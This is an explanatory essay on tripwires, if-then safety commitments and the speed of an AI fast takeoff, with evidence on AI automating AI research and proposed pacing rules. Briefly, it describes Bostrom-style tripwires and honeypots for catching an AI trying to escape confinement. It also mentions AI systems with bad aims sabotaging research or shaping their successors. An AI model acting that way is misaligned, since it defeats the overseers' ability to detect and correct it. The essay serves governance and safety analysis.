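# Tripwires Set in Advance as Governance for a Fast AI Takeoff

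## What is a tripwire, and what is a fast takeoff?

In AI governance, a tripwire is a condition set in advance that, once met, requires a specified action. The condition is usually that an AI model has a certain capability, and the action is a pause in development or stronger safeguards. For example, a company might decide that if its next model can break into well-defended computer networks unaided, nobody outside the company will get access to it until protections against misuse are working. A tripwire differs from ordinary caution because the company decides before it knows whether the condition will be met, and before it has a finished, valuable model that it would rather sell.

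Much of the interest in tripwires comes from a worry that AI could advance very quickly. AI systems already do part of the work of building new AI systems. Some people who study AI risk think this could set off a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a year or two, which is too short for ordinary lawmaking. Rules to govern such a takeoff may therefore need to be in force before it starts.

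### If-then commitments

Most tripwires are if-then commitments: if a model can do X, Y must be in place before work continues. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, wrote a primer on it in September 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. His main example is about advice on weapons.

The "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance (more than 10%, say) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and must keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them.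 A developer who cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

The X in such a rule is a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers the response. Google DeepMind, for instance, set one at the point where a model could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. A safety framework is the document in which a company publishes its rules for testing its strongest models and responding to the results. OpenAI's first one, the Preparedness Framework, graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards on, and could continue developing a model only if it scored high or lower.

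Tripwires appeal partly because people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can accept the same rule. Those who expect such models soon also expect restrictions soon, while those who think they are decades away expect to pay for little more than some testing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, recommended the approach to politicians who wanted "evidence-based" regulation, since restrictions take effect only after a test has produced the evidence.

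Critics object that a tripwire lets development continue until a test shows danger, even when nobody knows whether the model is safe. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper addressed to the UK's AI Safety Summit that year, argued that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that developers should have to produce affirmative evidence of safety before development continues. The difference matters because the tests are far from perfect, and a model may have a dangerous skill even if it fails the test for it.

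### From stopping a machine to binding a company

The word "tripwire" had a narrower meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that surpass human intelligence. His tripwires were mechanisms that "automatically detect and react to" an AI's attempts to escape confinement or break its rules. *Superintelligence 13*, a chapter guide written for an online reading group, describes testing the system without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. The developer might add a honeypot, a tempting opportunity to misbehave that would expose a system with bad aims. The guide also notes that shutting down one AI only delays the problem, because someone less careful can build the next one. Tripwire proposals have faced this difficulty ever since.

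Bostrom's tripwire acts on a machine, but the tripwires that companies began to publish in 2023 are commitments that bind people, who must read the test result, accept it and then do something expensive, and who can refuse. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sets out safety levels loosely modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024. None of the three explained how it had chosen its thresholds. Karnofsky noticed this but did not fault them, since thorough research on every threshold could have taken years, and companies would have kept developing models in the meantime.

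Others wanted the same mechanism in law. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, with requirements that relax if progress slows. They treated companies' own if-then commitments, which outsiders would scrutinise, as a stopgap "to bridge the time until regulations are complete". They also wanted developers to bear the burden of showing that their plans kept risk within acceptable limits, so their proposal drew on both sides of the dispute over defaults.

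That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI risk. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in France in 2025, in which they would name thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and say what they would do on reaching one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

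By the end of 2024, the form of the rule was familiar, but where to put the triggers was still an open question. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six capabilities as triggers: two involving chemical and biological weapons, two involving cyberattacks, one involving persuasion, and one involving the automation of AI research. To qualify, a capability had to pose a risk of very large-scale damage, such as a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. It also had to require safeguards that are hard to build in a hurry, because a danger that a company can fix quickly and easily when it arises needs no commitment in advance. Karnofsky offers the list as a starting point and leaves many objections unanswered. He also discloses that he has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who is Anthropic's president.

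### Recursive self-improvement

The tripwire for automated AI research is the one that connects this approach to a fast takeoff. The reasoning behind it dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities would therefore design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay sceptical of the modern version of the argument.

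That descendant is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do it faster. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature, Wen (2026) stresses that optimising a system repeatedly does not count as recursive unless each gain increases the capacity to produce further gains.

Anthropic is the best-documented example of how far along this is. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production software, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system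 that fully autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says "We are not there yet".

Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a better one in a report commissioned by Anthropic and summarised by Salvaggio. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained as much on benchmarks in one year as they would earlier have gained in two, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the figure. If the estimate is right, research is moving at twice its former pace, which is a large effect but still far from an explosion. Wen's survey similarly reports that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study has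 yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### How fast is fast?

Writers use "fast takeoff" for very different lengths of time. Bostrom meant minutes, hours or days. He called a takeoff of months or years "moderate" and one of decades or centuries "slow". Most of the governance debate is about takeoffs of months or years, and that is what "fast takeoff" means here.

His model of the process fits on one line, which *Superintelligence 6*, the same reading group's guide to an earlier chapter, sets out:

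rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort. While human researchers supply the effort, it grows about as fast as the company can hire. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, and from then on effort rises with ability. If effort is proportional to ability and recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to ability, ability grows only linearly. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is therefore about whether the remaining problems get harder as quickly as the researchers get better.

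The reading-group guide gives an example of a feedback loop far short of crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working time using it, they save 0.05% of their working time. They then produce their next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a gain to cause runaway growth. To get near crossover, the product would have to do most of the staff's work. Bostrom thought that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely after that point. The guide's author was unconvinced, as was the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. The technology writer Kevin Kelly objected that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes.

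Building chip factories is slow, so people single out the software-only takeoff, which better algorithms and training would drive on chips that already exist. Bengio and colleagues estimate that, as of 2023, AI chips were becoming about 1.4 times as cost-effective each year and training algorithms about 2.5 times as efficient. If automated researchers compressed five years of that algorithmic progress into one, the same chips would do nearly a hundred times as much useful training as before.

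Karnofsky notes that the leading research teams had no more than a few hundred people each, and that a model able to do their work might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers. It is unclear whether so many could find enough to do with a fixed stock of chips, since experiments need chips too. The most important point for governance is that a software-only takeoff could happen inside a single company, with no new construction or large purchase for an outsider to notice.

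### Thresholds, pauses and pledges about rivals

The commitments made so far fall into three families, and they fail in different ways, so it helps to keep them apart.

Rules built on capability thresholds require stronger safeguards. When a model reaches a certain level, the company tightens its security or its controls on misuse and continues its work. Karnofsky's weapons example is mostly this kind of rule.

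Pause commitments require work to stop. One example is OpenAI's original rule against further development of a model that scored critical. Another is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which nobody may use a new model to improve its successors. It applies even without a dangerous test result. Google DeepMind's first framework stated that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. The company could therefore meet this commitment without pausing.

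Some pledges depend on what a rival does. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI (AI about as capable as people across most work) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes an opposite kind of clause, which lets a company drop its commitments if a rival that keeps none is close to building more capable models. Both clauses leave the company to judge whether a rival is careful or careless, and although it can test its own models, it has to guess about everyone else's.

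### The strong and the weak thesis

The case for tripwires in a fast takeoff rests on a claim about timing, and people make that claim in two strengths.

The strong thesis is that only rules made in advance can work. In the extreme version, in Bostrom's book, humanity's fate depends on preparations already in place, because "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". That is persuasive for a takeoff of hours. Over several months people would notice, and a defender of the strong thesis would have to show that they could not agree on a response and carry it out in the time left. A second argument for the thesis applies however long the takeoff lasts. An essay on Bostrom published by the IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technologies, explains that controls have to come before superintelligence because afterwards the AI may hold a decisive advantage,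 and it may be too late to impose anything on it.

The weak form holds only that rules made in advance work better than rules made late. Transformer notes that if legislators wait for a model to cross a tripwire and then need 24 months to pass a law, the law may come too late. It would certainly come too late if the takeoff lasted one year. In a ten-year takeoff, the law would pass with eight years left, but advance rules would still have covered the first two years.

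The strong thesis fails if even one institution, such as a government with emergency powers or a company's own board, could improvise in time. The weak thesis would survive that, but a rule written early may set its trigger in the wrong place or guard against an outdated danger. Karnofsky concedes in his primer that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. He also warns that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be developed enough to contain them.

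## Why would the rules have to exist before a takeoff begins?

People who want rules in force before a takeoff usually argue first that AI might advance faster than anyone can make law. They add that the decisive steps might happen inside a company, where outsiders cannot see them. They also argue that whoever is ahead will have the most to lose from new limits, and that agreement is easier before anyone knows who will lead. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a verifiable way to pause AI development worldwide should exist before AI can build its own successors, according to The Next Web.

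Any one of the four claims could be false while the others are true. All four support the weak thesis, that early rules work better than late ones, but the strong thesis, that only early rules can work, depends almost entirely on the claim about speed.

### How long does a response take?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contrasts the "several years" that Congress can take to act with the pace of AI. In that time, he thinks, AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. The comparison becomes more precise if the response is split into three parts:

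response time = detection + decision + implementation

Responding to a takeoff takes time for detection, decision and implementation. People who can act must learn that the takeoff has begun, they must agree on a rule, and companies must comply with it. The response helps only if all three together take less time than the takeoff. A rule made in advance removes most of the decision time, though somebody still has to confirm that its condition has been met. It shortens detection and implementation only if the people who write it plan for those as well.

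The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began another 24 months later, in August 2026.

California was much quicker with SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most capable models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in late September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The decision took about nine months and implementation about three. But Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom had vetoed it. The decision took about 20 months if counted from that first attempt.

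A recent example of late detection comes from the independent evaluator METR, which published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR's reviewers judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though they agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The public therefore learned of a possible crossing almost four months later, from evaluators with unusually good access.

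The table below applies these durations to takeoffs of three lengths, counting from the start of the takeoff. All figures are in months. The one month for confirming a trigger and all three figures in the last row are assumptions.

| Route | Detection + decision + implementation | Total | 6-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 5-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law at the pace of the EU AI Act | 4 + 39 + 24 | 67 | 61 late | 49 late | 7 late |
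| New law at the pace of SB 53, counting the vetoed bill | 4 + 20 + 3 | 27 | 21 late | 9 late | 33 to spare |
| New law at the pace of SB 53 alone | 4 + 9 + 3 | 16 | 10 late | 2 to spare | 44 to spare |
| Rule made in advance | 4 + 1 + 3 | 8 | 2 late | 10 to spare | 52 to spare |
| Rule made in advance, with inspectors in place and a rehearsed response | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 | 3 to spare | 15 to spare | 57 to spare |

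In a five-year takeoff, a legislature as quick as California's has plenty of time, and making the rule in advance saves only eight months. In an eighteen-month takeoff, those eight months are nearly half of the available time. In a six-month takeoff, every ordinary law comes too late, and a rule made in advance does too if detection still takes four months and compliance three. For the fastest takeoffs, having inspectors already at work matters as much as having the rule.

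These durations show how long ordinary lawmaking takes when legislatures are in no great hurry. A frightened government using emergency powers could act faster.

### Estimates of takeoff speed

The speed of a takeoff determines which column of the table matters. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023 that a takeoff could be very fast. If AI could do all the cognitive work of an AI company's researchers, the chips that trained it could run a great many copies of it. In Davidson's toy calculation, the chips can run 40 million forward passes a second. A forward pass is one run of the network and produces roughly one word. Even if the AI needed a thousand passes to match one second of human thought, that would equal 40,000 people working around the clock, compared with the hundreds of researchers AI companies had at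 the time.

Davidson thought there was a real possibility that software progress would then run ten times as fast. At the rate of improvement that the research group Epoch AI had measured, ten years of progress in one year would make training algorithms 10,000 times as efficient. He compared this to going from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4 within a year, except that the starting point would be a system already as good as the best researchers. At that pace, software would make more than thirteen years of progress in the sixteen months needed for a law like SB 53, so the law would end up regulating systems quite unlike those that had prompted it.

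Whether such a burst would keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Davidson imagines a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month and needs three papers to double the efficiency of its own software. After three months, the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress speeds up, even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. At six papers, twice the original number, the pace stays the same. Epoch's estimate for image-recognition software fell slightly on the accelerating side, but the data were noisy and might not apply to more general AI. Davidson notes that even if each doubling took longer than the last, there could be a temporary period of tenfold progress.

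In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, at the research organisation Forethought, used this reasoning to estimate probabilities. They ran simulations based on their guesses about the initial speed-up, how fast ideas get harder to find, and how far software can improve before it hits a limit. They thought it about 60% likely that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that they would compress more than ten years into the same period.

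The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has a more detailed simulation, the AI Futures Model. Once AI has fully automated coding, the speed of its takeoff depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing good problems and experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran the model with Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026. In 51% of the simulations, improvements in taste alone were enough to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. The median date for superintelligence was mid-2030.

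That is an arrival date, but using the table requires a duration. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals, uses 1.5 years, only as an example, for the time between fully automated coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The group stresses how uncertain it is about takeoff speed. If the figure is about right, the eighteen-month column applies.

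### The bottleneck objection

All these estimates assume that large numbers of AI researchers would find something useful to do. Davidson considered three reasons they might not, including that ideas become harder to find and that a company might have to wait months to retrain its models before it could use new algorithms. He thought the company could use shorter training runs. If algorithms had become 10,000 times as efficient, training for one month instead of three would still give a 3,333-fold gain.

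Davidson thought the strongest objection was that AI research is largely trial and error on expensive chips, and extra thinking does not make a three-week experiment finish sooner. He replied that researchers waste a lot of computing power. They run buggy experiments, let experiments continue after the answer is clear, and learn less from the results than they could. A large supply of careful labour would reduce this waste. Nobody knew by how much, since no scientific field had ever received so much extra labour while its other resources stayed fixed. Some economists he had spoken to expected a speed-up of two or three times at most.

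Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what would have to be true for acceleration to sustain itself with no extra people or chips. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the rate of new discoveries in two ways, directly and by making AI a more capable researcher, so the condition is:

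(effect of algorithms on discovery) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on discovery) > 1

In ordinary industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below one, and growth continues only because firms keep adding researchers. AI adds the product in the second bracket. The economists then calibrated the condition with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the current gain at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

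By that estimate, no self-sustaining acceleration was under way in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They do not rule out crossing the line soon, because they see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising. Crossing it would not guarantee a long explosion, since the effect of better AI on discovery could fall again as chips, data or human labour ran short.

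Past data do not settle whether chips would be the constraint. Two of the same economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, earlier fitted two models to figures on staff and computing power at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Labour could largely replace chips in one model, but not in the other, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the biggest models.

### What AI did for AI research in 2026

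The companies have begun to measure some of this directly. Anthropic's June account also included a test in which each new model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This is a huge improvement, but on a task with one clear measure of success, which much of research lacks.

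Anthropic's test of judgement is closer to what a takeoff would require. Anthropic showed models real research sessions, cut off just before the researcher took a wrong turn, and asked for the next step. Mythos Preview chose better than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model released the previous November. But the researcher was about to make a mistake in every session, so the result does not mean that the model has better judgement in general. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no cause for concern in Anthropic's account, and that progress might or might not speed up.

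In November, OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) on tasks that researchers had handed to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

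OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not by itself show that the agents improved. A completion rate also does not measure how fast research as a whole is moving. Suppose agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. The work would still take 54% as long as before, so research would be less than twice as fast. An explosion requires agents to take over nearly all of the work, including the tasks they are now worst at.

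TasteVal comes closest to measuring the skill the AI Futures Model depends on. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The main measure is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This ratio has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

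The same experiment looks much less alarming if one ignores computing time and compares only the final scores with the experts'. By that measure, models have improved at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Newer models reach an expert's result with far less computing time, but their best results are not improving any faster. Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 of the AI-designed solutions, and it found no components that were new to the literature, either in those solutions or in the experts'. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, as is often the case in real research, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though four tasks are too few to be sure.

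If the three-month doubling continued, the share of the AI Futures Model's simulations in which taste alone drives acceleration would rise from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the economists' model, the continued doubling would satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration across most of the plausible range, provided AI does all the research. If people still account for a third of research spending, the condition holds only in the upper half of that range, and it fails altogether once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn describe these as naive extrapolations. The extrapolations assume that AI improves at choosing problems, which TasteVal does not test, as quickly as it improves at designing experiments.

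Only one of these measurements is about overall pace, and that is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate is sensitive to method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Fist and Khan, policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, report that Epoch's index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

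The measurements show AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and probably some acceleration at one leading company. They don't show a takeoff or rule out an eighteen-month one starting soon, so the claim about speed is serious but far from certain.

### What can outsiders see?

The evidence for the claim about secrecy is stronger. Fist and Khan observe that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release, and this gap would matter more if progress sped up. Even METR, which worked for eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data, had to leave out most of its best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, which was that the information could speed up other developers.

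Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the company was to the threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is also becoming harder for the evaluators themselves.

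Secrecy is a problem for every kind of response, including tripwires. If nobody outside the company can tell that a threshold has been crossed, a rule that takes effect at that threshold depends entirely on the company's honesty. Secrecy is, however, a reason to arrange access early, since outsiders cannot negotiate access, hire staff and learn a company's systems in the first months of a takeoff. In 2023 Davidson urged companies to track the pace of their software progress, test whether AI could do research tasks unaided, and measure how much it helped their staff. He wanted outside oversight and strong information security in place by the time these measurements showed early warning signs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further and commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with continuing, employee-like access.

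### Would the leaders resist, and would an early deal be easier?

A company that is ahead because its AI does much of its research would lose a lot by accepting limits on that research. Asked a hypothetical question in OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), accused Anthropic of acting on this incentive. He argued that a company that has the best model and wants everyone to slow down should stop using that model for its own research, and that Anthropic was doing the opposite. Howard opposes slowing down and would rather make the technology open to all.

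But in September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer and called for the industry to slow the pace. More than 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed a letter to ask the government to support the development of tools for pacing, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it from their official accounts. Scientific American reported that some sceptics read Anthropic's warnings as business strategy.

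Self-interest can explain part of this, because a leader can keep its lead under a limit that applies to everyone. Amodei's plan fits that explanation, since Anthropic accepts the inspectors on its own, but limits on the rate of progress have to wait until companies coordinate. So the claim that leaders have the most to lose is strongest for limits that apply only to them.

The idea that early agreement is easier is older than the debate over AI. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, argued that people accept general rules more readily when they cannot tell how those rules will affect them later. An AI company unsure whether it will be first or third has reason to want a rule that restrains whoever is first. By 2026 that uncertainty had partly gone. Howard already called Anthropic "the current top lab", although the order may change again.

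Before a takeoff begins, people are still uncertain how fast it will be, and negotiators can use that uncertainty to reach an agreement. The AI Futures Project suggests a nine-month waiting period, which would slow a fast takeoff a great deal and a gradual one much less. People who doubt that a fast takeoff will happen should therefore expect the waiting period to be only a small burden.

Experience since 2023 is a problem for the claim that the rules must exist before a takeoff begins, because political will has grown as the danger has become easier to see. Amodei writes that it was hard in those early years to persuade policymakers to do much, and that many became more open to action after Mythos Preview showed what AI could do in cyberattacks. He also defends having waited, arguing that binding laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks,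 which is why Anthropic supported transparency laws first. The EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to write rules early. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

Fist and Khan expect that if AI began to advance much faster, the public would demand action and politicians would respond with badly designed or draconian measures. That is a reason to draft good options beforehand, which is a more modest aim than having rules already in force.

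### Where the word "only" comes from

Resistance from leading companies and the difficulty of a late agreement would make late rules weaker or slower to arrive, but not impossible. Secrecy could make a late response impossible, but it would also disable an advance rule unless inspectors were already inside. The claim that only advance rules can work therefore depends on a takeoff being shorter than the fastest response anyone could improvise, and SB 53 is probably not the fastest such response.

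The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down "with essentially no further preparation", although preparing would make the policy cheaper and more effective. Suppose detection took four months, the decision one and enforcement one, for a total of six. In a six-month takeoff, the response would arrive at the very end, and the strong thesis that only advance rules could work would be close to right. In an eighteen-month takeoff, it would arrive with a year to spare. Anyone who still held the thesis would have to argue on political grounds, not from the speed of AI, that governments would fail to use the time.

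## What would a tripwire for AI that improves AI have to specify?

By late 2026, many people who worked on AI wanted a way to slow automated AI research but had not agreed on what that would involve. Leicht (2026) warned in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that if nobody worked out the mechanisms soon, policymakers would choose a flawed one.

A usable rule needs at least a trigger, a safety margin before the danger point, a test with a schedule, and a required action. It also has to specify who applies it, what ends the restriction, and who may change the rule.

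### What goes wrong when a part is missing

The trigger is especially hard to write for AI research. The AI Futures Project is confident that an aggressive slowdown should begin at about the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. No company will test this, so one that wants to continue can say it has not reached that point. The group acknowledges that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached this milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. A rule can avoid this dispute by using an easily observed event as the trigger, such as the end of a training run, but it then applies to harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

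The trigger also has to come before the danger point, because a company's models can keep improving between tests and while people decide what to do. How far before depends on how fast the ability grows:

growth before anyone acts = 2^((months between tests + months to respond) ÷ months per doubling)

Suppose a company tests every three months and needs another month to confirm a result and act on it. In the worst case, its models reach the trigger just after a test and improve for four more months before the company acts. On one of TasteVal's measures, AI's efficiency at research has been doubling every three months. At that rate it would grow 2.5-fold in four months, so the trigger would have to be set at about 40% of the dangerous level. On the same study's slower measure, which doubles every 14.6 months, the trigger could be set at about 83%. Both trends come from a single experiment,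 so the right margin is very uncertain.

A test just before release comes too late for this kind of tripwire, because the dangerous use happens inside the company and can begin as soon as training ends. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore proposes that companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. Without a fixed schedule, a company can delay the test until the model has done months of research.

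If the required action is vague, a company can obey the rule and change nothing. Google DeepMind's first framework had this weakness because it accepted "additional protocols" in place of a pause. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, has proposed an if-then rule that also leaves the action partly undefined. If automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff away from it. Companies could shift them to wider use of existing AI or to research that makes automation safer. IFP doesn't specify which research should count or how to divide the resources. It also notes that AI might still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today.

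A tripwire has to specify who decides whether a company has crossed it, or the company will judge its own product. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training, through a defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power but expects officials to make contested judgement calls whatever the procedure, because nobody can yet measure these risks well.

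The rule needs to state when a halt ends, because rivals will keep working during it. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because it could no longer copy their advances. The United States could therefore halt alone for about a year before losing its lead, and the pressure to keep that lead would probably end a halt with no stated ending, whether or not the research had become safer. During a longer international halt, chips that companies weren't using for research would pile up, and they could drive a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

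Finally, a tripwire would have to specify who can change it, because a rule that nobody can change will go out of date, and one that the company can loosen by itself hardly binds it. Amodei's answer is to make the rule easy to tighten. A government agency could lengthen the waiting period, and states could go further than federal law, which he says should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Proposals often neglect this part. The AI Futures Project classifies possible rules by what they target, how they encourage compliance, who enforces them, who audits them and what the auditor can see, but not by who may amend them or what ends them.

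### Four designs from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project drafted four designs in about a week in August 2026 and calls them tentative. It would introduce them roughly in order of difficulty, but would use only one of the middle two.

The simplest rule is a temporary halt on improving the best models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Companies would keep their revenue, and auditors would have only one thing to check. But a company could generate training data early and save it, and its staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Exempting safety research would be difficult, because auditors would struggle to tell it apart from research that makes models more capable. The group regards the halt as a stopgap until a rule that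 allows training is ready.

Limits on how companies divide their computing power would let training continue on a small budget. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not have to make the difficult judgement of whether work counts as safety or capability research, because a company that hid capability research in the safety share would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

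Publishing safety experiments would reveal the algorithms used in them, so researchers may avoid using the company's real ones, which would make the work less useful. The group would therefore start the safety share at about 5% and raise it only once the research was producing safety progress without much capability progress. The customer share has a loophole, because a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and sell the data back. The rule would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data.

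The third design limits which models may help with AI research. Companies could use only models that finished training at least a set number of months earlier, and the group suggests nine. The public would then usually get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research. The delay would also postpone the point at which an AI with bad aims is skilled enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to share those aims. Auditors would have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research, and exceptions for testing and safety work would make that harder. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog added that it is unclear when training ends. The reader also worried that capabilities would build up without real-world evidence of how the new models behave, although customers' use would provide some.

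The last design limits risk itself. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would each forecast the chance that a company's work in the coming period leads to catastrophe, and the government would cap the weighted average. The company could choose how to comply, for example by using slower but safer algorithms or withdrawing a model that had tried to sabotage its work.

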